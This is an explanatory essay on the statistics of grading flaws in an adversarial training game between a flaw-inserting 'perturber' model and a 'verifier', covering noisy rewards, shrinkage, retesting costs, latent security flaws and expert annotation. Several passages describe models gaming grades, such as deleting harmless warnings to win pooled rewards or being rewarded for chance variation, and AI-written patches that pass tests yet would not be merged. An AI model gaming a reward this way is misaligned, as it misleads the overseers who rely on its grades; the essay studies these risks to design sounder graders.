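A larger share of positive results are false when real flaws are rarer. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) considers 1,000 tests, 100 of which involve a real effect. With the same power and threshold, they produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positives are false. If the power is only 30%, which *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* describes as common in neuroscience, the false share rises to 60%.

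A grader who used 30 readers per version to save money would have a similar problem. With only about 14% power to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, the grader would accept 28 of the 200 harmful edits and the same 40 harmless ones. The grader would also overestimate the harm of those 28, because with so few readers a difference has to reach about 22 points to be significant. A flaw that really adds 10 points can pass only if it looks more than twice as bad as it is.

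### The luckiest edit

The trouble is greater when the grader pays more for larger effects. Suppose all 1,000 edits are harmless and readers choose wrongly 20% of the time with every version. With 30 readers per version, the measured difference has a standard error of 10.3 points, meaning that it typically misses the true value of zero by about that much. The largest of many such results will be much further out. *VST (2026)*, a paper on AI agents that search for trading strategies, uses this approximation for the largest of N independent results, in standard errors:

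expected maximum ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the bell curve. For N = 1,000 the formula gives about 3.25 standard errors, so the luckiest harmless edit will appear to raise wrong choices by about 33 points. That is 10 extra mistakes in a group of 30, slightly more than the gap in the product-review experiment. A perturber that earns its reward from such grades is being rewarded for chance variation.

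With 290 readers per version, the harmless edit with the largest measured effect still appears to add about 11 points by chance, more than the real flaws add in the example above. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem that anyone who picks the option with the highest noisy estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

How much this damages training is less clear, because luck doesn't repeat. If the perturber makes the same harmless edit again, new readers will probably show no effect, and over many rounds the accidental rewards tend to cancel out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a grader sometimes rewards bad answers and sometimes rejects good ones. In their model, the direction of learning depends on one number:

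J = share of good answers rewarded − share of bad answers rewarded

If J is above zero, training still reaches the right behaviour, but more slowly. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it learns the wrong behaviour. Their experiments with a small model on programming tasks showed the same turning point.

For the perturber, a "good answer" is a harmful edit. Tests with 290 readers per version give J = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and tests with 30 give J = 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09. With the mix of edits described above, Rad and colleagues' formula implies that the smaller tests would initially train the perturber about a fifth as fast per update, for about a tenth of the price. Many cheap, noisy grades might therefore be better value for training than a few precise ones. But with J at only 0.09, harmless edits could start to pass as often as harmful ones if smoothing over a deleted sentence makes readers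 slightly more careless.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately added errors to the grades used to train a model to write short Python programs. When they reversed the grades of all attempts at a problem 20% of the time, the final score was within 1 point of the score from training with correct grades, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly 3 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

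An outcome test is likely to make a different kind of mistake, because luck affects each edit separately. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the grades of individual attempts 10% of the time, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed whole groups at the same rate and 90.0% with correct grades. This comparison rests on only two runs. They also drew new errors each time the model received a problem, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the same mistake recurs, as it would with a model reader that always gives too much weight to a certain word.

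A lucky high score does more lasting damage if the training system saves the highest-scoring edits, for example as hard cases for the verifier or as examples for the next perturber. The grader should check those edits again before the system saves them.

### Getting more from each reader

Some people read carefully and some don't, and in a small test one group may happen to get more of the careful ones. Pairing removes this difference by comparing each reader with herself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for comparing two models on the same questions. If both sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the sample. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of a third for this case, but his formula gives a half.)

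One person can't test both versions of a document, so a grader has to pair the flawed version of one document with the sound version of another. One reader might get the flawed drug summary and a sound vaccine leaflet, while another gets the sound summary and a flawed leaflet. The grader has to prepare more material, and a reader who spots a gap in one document may become suspicious of the next.

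Model readers don't have this problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

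Each person can also make several decisions, such as choosing for four patients instead of one after reading the drug summary. Four choices by one person give less information than four by different people, because a careless reader is likely to get several wrong. In an example of Miller's, a third of the variance comes from lasting differences and the rest from chance on each answer. Four answers then halve the variance, and adding more can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

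If readers of the drug summary varied in the same way, the grader could use 145 readers per version instead of 290, but would collect 580 decisions instead of 290. At a flat $2 per decision, that doubles the cost. Using fewer readers saves money only if most of the cost is recruiting people and having them read, so that an extra question adds little.

The grader must also avoid counting the four choices as four people. Miller found that on one reading test, which asks several questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error one third of the true value. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

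### Borrowing information from similar flaws

A grader can pool flaws of one type, as Boutron and colleagues did with health news. Twenty deleted warnings, with 15 readers per version of each, would give 300 readers per version for estimating the average effect, at $60 per flaw. But every deletion then gets the same grade, including the harmless ones. Once the perturber learns that deleting warnings gets a high grade, it can get that grade by deleting warnings that nobody needs.

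Shrinking is a compromise between the pooled grade and the individual one. It moves each measured effect towards the group mean, and moves it further when the measurement is noisy:

shrunk effect = group mean + w × (measured effect − group mean)

w = V / (V + SE²)

V is the variance of the true effects within the group, and SE is the measurement's standard error. In the example with 200 harmful edits among 1,000, the mean effect is 2 points and V is 16. With 30 readers per version, w is 0.13, and a measured effect of 33 points shrinks to 6. With 290 readers, w is 0.59, and the same measurement shrinks to about 20.

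This needs no extra readers, and it has worked on real data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, took 167 experiments that Meta had run twice on different samples and predicted each second result from the first. Uniform shrinking reduced the average error by 12% compared with taking the first result at face value, but it pulled some real successes too far down. They therefore developed a version that shrinks extreme results less, which reduced the error by 21%.

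That version could be risky in a perturber game, where the grader expects chance to produce some extreme results. With 30 readers, it shrinks the 33-point measurement to about 24 points, although no edit in the example adds more than 10. Uniform shrinking also leaves the order of the edits unchanged if every edit in a group has the same number of readers, so the edit with the luckiest measurement still ranks first.

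Another correction uses the test's error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers (2025)* subtracts the false-acceptance rate from each reward of 0 or 1 and divides the result by J. If the test accepts 5% of harmless edits and 80% of harmful ones, the corrected reward is 1.27 for an accepted edit and −0.07 for a rejected one, which averages 1 for harmful edits and 0 for harmless ones. In experiments on mathematics problems with artificial errors in the rewards, training with this correction worked nearly as well as training with correct rewards. But the correction requires knowing the error rates, and individual rewards remain noisy.

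### Stopping early and testing again

A serious flaw may be obvious long before the last reader has answered. But if the grader checks the results five times during the test and stops as soon as the difference is significant at 5%, a harmless edit will appear to be a significant flaw about 14% of the time, because each check can produce a false positive. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%, but the maximum number of readers has to rise from 290 per version to about 360. A flaw that raises wrong choices from 20% to 50% would usually end the test at the first check, after about 70 readers per version.

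Most of the money goes on harmless edits, though, because there are four times as many of them in this example and their tests would nearly always run to the end. So the grader also needs a rule for stopping a test when the effect looks too small, and this rule will make it miss some real flaws. When a test stops early because of a large difference, its estimate also tends to be too high.

Retesting on new readers guards against chance results, because the second group's luck is independent of the first's. The table compares four plans for the same 1,000 edits. Unless stated otherwise, each full test is assumed to accept 5% of harmless edits.

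| Plan | Cost | Harmful edits accepted | Harmless edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with 290 readers per version | $1,160,000 | 160 | 40 |
| The same test, then a second for accepted edits | $1,392,000 | 128 | 2 |
| One test at the 0.1% level with 630 readers per version | $2,520,000 | 160 | 1 |
| A quick test with 30 readers per version, then 290 for survivors | $568,000 | 108 | 13 |

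The third plan follows Colquhoun's advice to require p ≤ 0.001. It keeps more of the real flaws than retesting does but costs nearly twice as much. In the last plan, an edit passes the quick test if at least two more readers out of 30 choose wrongly with the edited version. The quick test drops about a third of the harmful edits, but the plan costs about half as much as the first, and a perturber can always make more edits.

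For severity, the grader should use only the second result. Averaging it with the first would bring some of the luck back in.

### What machines cost

A hidden test that gives the same result every time needs only one run on each version of a program, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to it. It does apply when tests fail at random or when a model attempts the repair. Published prices for grading a single flaw are hard to find, but Plesner and colleagues report that each of their training runs took about 64 hours on an H100, an AI chip, which comes to $192 at an assumed $3 per hour. During each run, the model wrote thousands of programs and learned from the results. Testing one medium-sized flaw on people costs six times as much as one of these training runs.

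Model readers are also cheap. Suppose each reading takes 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the drug summary and 200 for the answer, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The 580 decisions then cost about $3.50, compared with $1,160 for people. Grading 1,000 flaws would cost about $3,500 instead of $1.16 million. These prices are assumptions too, and a model that reasons at length before answering would cost several times more.

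Collecting more answers from a model doesn't correct its bias, so some of the budget still has to go to human readers. Correcting the models' average with a random sample of 50 flaws, as described earlier, would cost $58,000 with 290 readers per version, or $6,000 with 30. Thirty might be enough, since the grader needs only the average over the 50 flaws.

### Counting deaths or counting treatments

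Hospitals face a similar choice between measuring what happens to patients and inspecting the care itself. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how many heart-attack patients it would take to tell a good hospital from a bad one, using either deaths (an outcome measure) or the number of patients given treatments that trials had shown to work (a process measure). At the time, those treatments were aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors.

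They imagined two hospitals with identical populations and 450 heart-attack admissions a year. Hospital A uses none of the treatments, and 30% of its patients die. They estimated from the trial results that full use would cut the death rate to 14%. Hospital B uses the treatments about 31% of the time, which lowers its death rate to 25%.

An inspector would need 1,350 patients from each hospital, or three years of admissions, to detect the difference from deaths, but only 27 from each to detect it from treatment records. If hospital B's death rate were 29%, the inspector would need 73 years to detect the difference by counting deaths and four months by counting treatments.

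The gap arises because most patients' survival doesn't depend on the difference in treatment. Use of the treatments differs by 31 percentage points between the two hospitals, but death rates differ by only 5. Mant and Hicks made generous assumptions about how many lives the treatments save, so in practice the difference in death rates would probably be even smaller.

The same thing happens with the drug summary, since many readers choose correctly without the liver warning and some choose wrongly with it. A grader could instead ask readers whether the drug can harm the liver. If 80% of readers of the sound version know this and 20% of readers of the flawed version do, the grader would need about 7 readers per version to detect the difference. But this is useful only if the grader already knows that knowing about the risk improves decisions. The hospital calculation relied on large randomised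 trials for that link, and nobody has run such trials for most facts that a perturber might delete.

Mant and Hicks also note that their process measure covers only the proven treatments and leaves out other factors, such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team. If those factors matter a lot, death rates are more useful than the calculation suggests.

In *Evaluating policy and service interventions*, Lilford, Chilton and colleagues give an example in which an outcome study needs about four times as many patients as a process study, even when every bad outcome results from the error in question. If the error accounts for a quarter of the risk, the outcome study needs more than 200 times as many. But they point out that each process observation can cost more to collect, because hospitals record deaths routinely, while somebody may have to read case notes to find out who received which drug.

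They also identify a case where outcomes are the better choice. A change such as hiring more nurses may slightly improve hundreds of tasks, each by too little to measure, so the only practical way to see the total effect is to look at patient outcomes. A grader faces the same problem with a report that slants its wording slightly in forty places. Each phrase may be too minor to object to, but readers' decisions reflect the combined effect of all forty.

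## Real flaws that outcome tests miss

A large sample can reveal a small effect, but only if the flaw can do harm during the test. A latent flaw is real but has no measurable effect under the conditions tested, so its grade will stay at about zero however often the same test is repeated. The conditions that make it harmful may never arise in the test, the harm may come later, or it may fall on someone whose losses the grader doesn't count. Another error may also cancel the flaw, or a careful reader may compensate for it.

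### Conditions that never arise

Suppose the drug summary omits a dangerous interaction with a common antibiotic. If none of the patients in the test takes that antibiotic, readers choose equally well whether or not the summary mentions the interaction, so the omission looks harmless.

Graders of code miss security flaws for the same reason. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imports documents from archives. The program may handle ordinary archives correctly but let an attacker's specially made archive write files outside the program's folder. Functional tests normally contain only ordinary archives, because they check that a program does what its users want. *DualGauge* (2025) argues that such tests can't detect this kind of failure because they only compare outputs.

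Several recent benchmarks therefore test function and security separately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features that developers of Python projects had first written insecurely and later repaired. They removed each feature and asked AI agents to rebuild it from a description of what it should do, with only a general reminder about security. Wu and colleagues did much the same with 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, but without the reminder. They set each task at three scales, from a single function to a large part of a project. Their security tests launch a known attack on the running program and check whether the attack succeeds. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared 32 models on 119 much shorter tasks, each a single function.

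| Tasks | Agent or model | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 features in Python projects | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| 450 tasks in seven languages | Six agents from 2026 | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
| 119 single functions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |

On a fourth benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent wrote code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of the tasks.

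The first two rows probably exaggerate how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure, since the researchers chose features that human programmers had already got wrong. Both teams also kept a task only if the original insecure code passed the functional tests, so those tests were certain to miss the flaw. But most of these were real vulnerabilities in real projects, and Zhao and colleagues had an average of 67 functional tests per task. (Some of Wu's co-authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One of those models helped write the tests and was also among the six agents, though it finished in the middle.)

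Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven families of models and found that newer models in each family had narrowed the gap by at least one measure, but none had closed it. Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly every model still wrote code that copied outside text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Such code will pass a functional test that logs one ordinary message.

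A security test is an outcome test, because it uses the program as an attacker would, so these flaws can be measured once somebody thinks of the attack. The perturber introduced the flaw, so a grader could require it to name the conditions under which the flaw does harm, then run the original and flawed versions under those conditions. Somebody would still have to judge whether the conditions were realistic, since a perturber could invent absurd ones.

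### Harm that comes later

Suppose a perturber copies the sales tax rule into six files instead of keeping it in one shared function. Every total is still correct. A year later the tax rate changes, and a programmer updates five of the files and misses the sixth.

Software researchers call this an evolvability defect. Such defects affect maintainability and long-term quality, and *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes them from functional defects, which affect what the program does. Most of the issues that human reviewers report are evolvability defects. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) cites a study by Mäntylä and Lassenius that put the share at 77%, and *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a figure of 75%.

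These are shares of what reviewers reported, so they depend on the reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found nearly the reverse for CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer: 75.9% of its reviews concerned function and 24.1% evolvability. Developers rejected about 56% of each kind. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found that fewer than 1% of human reviewers' comments in two large open-source communities were about security.

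In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of automated tests with reviews by maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, three of the 12 projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, that five AI models had written for problems in the benchmark. The main comparison used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

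Reviewers disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. That gap is a share of all problems, including ones the models failed. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

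The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had bugs or didn't solve the problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Better tests could have caught these failures. The remaining complaints were mostly about quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. A test of what the program does today can't detect these quality problems.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and didn't work properly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

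A complaint about quality may identify a future problem or just reflect taste. The maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches, although they rated those patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average. But small objections don't explain the whole gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results. When METR counted every patch rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

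The study has several limits. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also told them to ignore missing tests in the patches, which favoured the models. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, couldn't respond to comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better. The sample covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR also found signs that the gap was growing, but calls this evidence weak.

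Acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is sound either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI-written clean-ups it studied, including some that triggered new security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

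Bad code can also spread, because programmers and AI agents copy what is already there. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Across 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when the existing code was insecure. When agents built a new web application beside insecure ones that it didn't depend on, the effect was only 3.4%, compared with having no neighbouring applications. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time.

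A grader could use the same design to measure maintainability. The grader would ask an agent to change the tax rate in both the sound and flawed versions of the shop's code, then use hidden tests to measure how often it succeeds with each. This detects a harm that would otherwise appear a year later, but the grader has to guess which changes the project will need.

### Harm to somebody else

Zhao and colleagues describe an AI-written login function for Django, a tool for building websites. The function checks passwords correctly. But when an account has no usable password, it responds immediately, whereas the secure version does extra work so that every login takes about the same time. By timing the responses, an attacker can learn which usernames exist and target those people with phishing messages. This harms the website's users, but the developer who asked for the function sees it working.

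The same thing can happen with a drug summary that omits a warning about drowsiness. If the grader counts only the patient's pain and health, the loss won't include injuries to a cyclist whom the patient hits on the way home. A grader can include harm to other people, but only after thinking of who might be affected.

### Errors that cancel and readers who compensate

Suppose a perturber makes an appointment system store every appointment as an hour later than it really is, and makes the calendar page subtract an hour. Patients see the right times and every test of the page passes. If a programmer later adds reminders that use the stored times directly, every reminder will go out an hour late.

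The repair test also gives the wrong result when two errors cancel out. If a verifier correctly reports that the stored times are wrong, and a programmer fixes only that, the calendar will show every appointment an hour early. The accurate report gets no credit because the fix made the program worse. The grader can avoid this by running the program with each of the perturber's edits applied alone, which exposes both errors.

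Readers can also compensate for a flaw. Suppose instructions for replacing a light fitting leave out the step of switching off the power. Experienced electricians switch it off anyway, so a test on them shows no effect. That result is correct if only electricians will use the instructions, but badly wrong if homeowners will.

A grader who looks only at the final decision will also miss the effort of compensating for a flaw. If a hospital letter omits a recent kidney test, a careful doctor may order another before choosing a dose. She prescribes the same dose as she would have with the complete letter, but her patient waits an extra day and somebody pays for the second test. Counting delays and extra tests as part of the loss would give the omission a grade above zero.

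### Whether flaws without consequences matter

Latent flaws arguably should earn no reward. Somebody has to read every report a verifier writes, and a perturber rewarded for harmless flaws could produce them endlessly. A model also seems to gain nothing by learning to find a flaw that would never make a difference to anyone.

But this argument is about consequences in use, and a test only samples them. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 archives sent to the document importer is an attack, and that each attack costs $100,000. The security flaw then costs $1 per import on average. Another flaw puts page numbers in the wrong place, which costs users the equivalent of 1 cent per import. A test with 1,000 typical archives has only about a 1% chance of including an attack, so the page numbers will nearly always appear to be the worse flaw, although the security flaw does 100 times as much harm. Attackers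 also look for weaknesses, so attacks may become far more common once one of them finds the flaw.

A grade of zero misleads the verifier as well as the perturber. If the grader treats the edit as harmless, it counts the verifier's report of the missing security check as a false alarm. Over many rounds, the verifier would learn not to report missing security checks.

Judging by results can also reward luck. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles and how they turned out. The students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so the result was no further evidence of how good the decision was. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it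 with 692 and again found that outcomes affected ratings.

An outcome test removes some of this luck by averaging over many readers. But the readers all choose for the same few patients, and every run of a program uses the same inputs. If none of these cases involves the antibiotic or the attacker's archive, adding readers or runs won't reveal the flaw, and the grader has to vary the patients and inputs instead.

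Unlike the students, who already knew everything relevant, a grader often doesn't know whether a deleted sentence matters, so a test result is useful evidence. A harmful result under realistic conditions is fairly strong evidence that the edit can do damage. A test that finds no effect is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it covers only the conditions tested.

### True statements that do harm

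An edit can also make readers choose worse without being a flaw. The liver warning did this when it scared some readers into refusing the drug for the woman who needed it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 travellers to a region catches a serious disease, and a vaccine prevents it but causes an equally serious reaction in 1 person in 100,000. A leaflet describes the disease and the vaccine but not the reaction, and 20 of 200 readers refuse the vaccine. After somebody adds a true sentence about the reaction, 50 of 200 refuse.

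Among a million travellers, the extra sentence would lead another 150,000 to refuse. About 150 of them would catch the disease, while only one or two would avoid a reaction. An outcome test would therefore count the accurate sentence as a serious flaw, even if patients have a right to know about the reaction.

A training game that relied on the outcome alone would reward a perturber for inserting the sentence and a verifier for reporting it as a flaw. This would train the verifier to recommend hiding true risks from patients.

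There is little direct evidence on how often accurate statements do harm, but one experiment with an AI agent shows how it could happen. Zhao and colleagues accurately told the agent which type of security weakness to avoid in each task. The share of solutions that worked fell from 57.0% to 55.4%, while the share that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. A grader who ran only the functional tests would have concluded that the warning did harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent told to think about security may neglect other requirements. But out of 186 solutions, only about 3 fewer worked and about 6 more both worked and were secure, so both changes could be due to chance.

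The grader could test a clearer wording of the vaccine leaflet that puts the two risks side by side. If refusals fall back to about 20 in 200, a verifier would be right to criticise how the original sentence presented the risk. If they stay near 50, even a clear and accurate warning leads some readers to choose badly.

As with the misleading stroke leaflet, all the harm here comes from readers' own mistakes. Both leaflets count as harmful under the outcome test, so somebody has to judge which one treats its readers fairly.

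## Expert annotation, and how to divide the work with outcome tests

An expert can judge flaws that outcome tests get wrong, such as the missing antibiotic interaction or the vaccine leaflet's failure to mention a rare reaction. But she doesn't see how other readers respond to the text, so she has to predict how much harm a flaw does.

### Grading a document as a whole

In span annotation, people highlight the faulty words and categorize each highlight. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, applied the method to three kinds of text, but acknowledge that it isn't well suited to omissions or overall style. For flaws like these, an expert can use a checklist of what the document should contain, such as the CONSORT checklist for trial reports. The expert can also answer questions about the whole document, such as whether it is thorough, and rate severity on a written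 scale.

A checklist for the drug summary might include the dose, the benefit, common side effects and serious ones. A physician working through it would notice that the summary lists no serious side effects, without having to highlight anything. But a summary that mentions one serious risk and omits another would still pass. A perturber could also learn to delete only facts that the checklist doesn't cover.

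*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a set of questions for grading AI-written summaries of patients' notes. In the question on omissions, a missing fact is "pertinent" if it "would prompt an immediate or future action", and "potentially pertinent" if it is only useful to know. If a specialist's note recommends that the family doctor order a bone scan, leaving this out is a pertinent omission because the family doctor has to act on it. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent.

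| Score | Omissions in the summary |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 4 | Some potentially pertinent |
| 3 | One pertinent |
| 2 | One pertinent and several potentially pertinent |
| 1 | More than one pertinent |

Physicians using this scale grade omissions by the consequences they predict, not by measured consequences. The researchers checked, among other things, that physicians gave similar scores and that summaries with deliberate mistakes scored worse than good ones. They didn't give the summaries to other doctors and record whether anyone forgot to order the scan.

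The scale also counts omissions without regard to their severity. A summary that leaves out only a penicillin allergy scores 3, while one that leaves out two routine follow-up appointments scores 1. A perturber rewarded for low scores would therefore do better by deleting the appointments than the allergy. Grading single flaws would require a scale that distinguishes between the actions a doctor might fail to take.

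Five physicians' scores for omissions had a reliability of 0.79, where 1 means perfect consistency. This describes the average of all five, and a standard formula converts it to other numbers of raters:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater. Working backwards from 0.79 gives about 0.43 for one physician and 0.61 for two, so a score from only one physician would be much noisier. Even these figures ignore any consistent difference in strictness between physicians. Scores for omissions also varied more when the patient's notes were longer, perhaps because there was more to leave out. An evaluation typically took ten or eleven minutes.

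### How experts checked FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws from five sets of written solutions and arguments, and used a different method of checking for each.

For the medical set, the researchers chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians answered each question and criticised the model's reasoning, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable and left them out of the main results.

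The clinicians' expectations may have affected their judgments. After 149 questions, the researchers told them that the model did poorly on this set. For the clinician who reviewed every question, agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the official answer rose from 46% to 58%. The nine who shared the second review showed no significant change. An expert who expects a flaw in every document may well find one in a sound document, so a grader should mix in sound versions.

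The programming set combined outcome tests with expert review. A model inserted bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept a bug only if the program then failed its tests. Two programmers judged each program. If they called it wrong, they had to supply an input on which it failed, and if they called it right, they had to supply four inputs that it handled correctly. A computer science lecturer decided the 32 of 650 cases in which the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label. The researchers removed two problems whose results depended on the software used to run them.

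For a set of difficult science questions, experts edited model-written wrong solutions to make the errors subtler while keeping the location of the first error clear. For the mathematics and engineering set, the researchers themselves reviewed 95 solutions that a model had corrupted. Four of these reached the right answer despite significant errors, so a test of the final answer would have missed those errors.

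The last set contains 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. At least two experts judged each sentence, working independently except on five of the surgery questions. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as flawed if both experts objected and ambiguous if only one did. In law, which had three reviewers, a sentence counted as flawed if at least two objected.

| Field | Correct | Ambiguous | Flawed | Ambiguous, as a share of all sentences with an objection |
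|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 119 | 45 | 104 | 30% |
| Evidence law | 104 | 58 | 92 | 39% |
| Lojban | 528 | 308 | 1,102 | 22% |
| Surgery | 1,306 | 479 | 598 | 44% |

Recchia and colleagues left the ambiguous sentences out when they tested models. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes some real flaws that only one expert noticed.

### Whether, where and how bad

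Experts may agree that a piece of work is flawed without agreeing on what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues found that individual programmers gave the correct verdict on 98% of the programs. The programmers also reviewed written arguments about whether a program worked. Their explanations of an argument's errors matched the reference explanations 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for bad reasons. A language model judged the matches, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.

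Annotators often disagree about where an error is. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to highlight errors in AI-written descriptions of hotels. The overlap between two groups' highlights had an F1 of 0.28 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.11 to 0.20 when the error type also had to match. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, so carelessness probably explains part of the disagreement.

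Better annotators disagree too. Kasner and colleagues cite an agreement score of 0.31 among experts who marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles, measured before the experts settled their differences. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement on both location and category. In another task, Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 of the annotations made by their crowd workers, who had passed a qualifying test, and judged 49 correct, 31 incorrect, and 17 in the wrong category. The rest were partly correct or impossible to decide.

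Reviewers can agree about a non-local flaw even when their highlights overlap little. Two reviewers of the tutoring study could highlight different sentences and mean the same flaw. Two others might both highlight the conclusion for different reasons, one because of motivation and the other because the study is too small. Asking each expert to describe the flaw in a sentence, and comparing the descriptions, avoids both problems.

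A grader should measure disagreement about severity separately, using only flaws that both experts accept as real. Schmidtová and colleagues assessed 60 of the crowd workers' highlights for their likely effect on the hotel-booking business. They found no error in 32. They rated 13 as low impact because customers were unlikely to complain, 13 as medium because customers might complain, and 2 as high, mainly because customers would probably want compensation. Scoring these four groups from 0 to 3 gives an average severity of 0.75 for all 60 highlights and 1.6 for the 28 real errors. Two experts with identical views on severity could therefore give very different averages if one of them included many false alarms.

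Like the physicians, Schmidtová and colleagues were predicting what people would do, and they had no record of actual complaints to compare with their ratings.

### Two ways to label a step in a proof

Mathematical reasoning offers the closest direct comparison between expert annotation and outcome tests. Researchers there train verifiers, which they call process reward models, to judge each step of a solution. The training labels can come from people who read each step and decide whether it is right. They can also come from Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues the solution several times from the step:

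success rate of a step = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

A common rule samples eight continuations from a step and labels the step correct if at least one succeeds. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and corrects the mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the rule will label the wrong step correct more often than not. Now suppose a step in a much harder problem is right, but the model can finish the solution only 10% of the time. The success rate is the same, so the rule will label this correct step wrong 43% of the time.

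The label therefore depends on both the step and the model that continues the solution from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judging whether a step is correct, which a verifier needs to do, from predicting whether a solution will succeed from there, which is what Monte Carlo labels do.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones. On problems the model could rarely solve, the Monte Carlo labels tended to place the first error too early, because the model failed even from correct steps. Labels from a strong mathematical model tended to place the error too late on problems it usually solved, because it could recover from mistakes.

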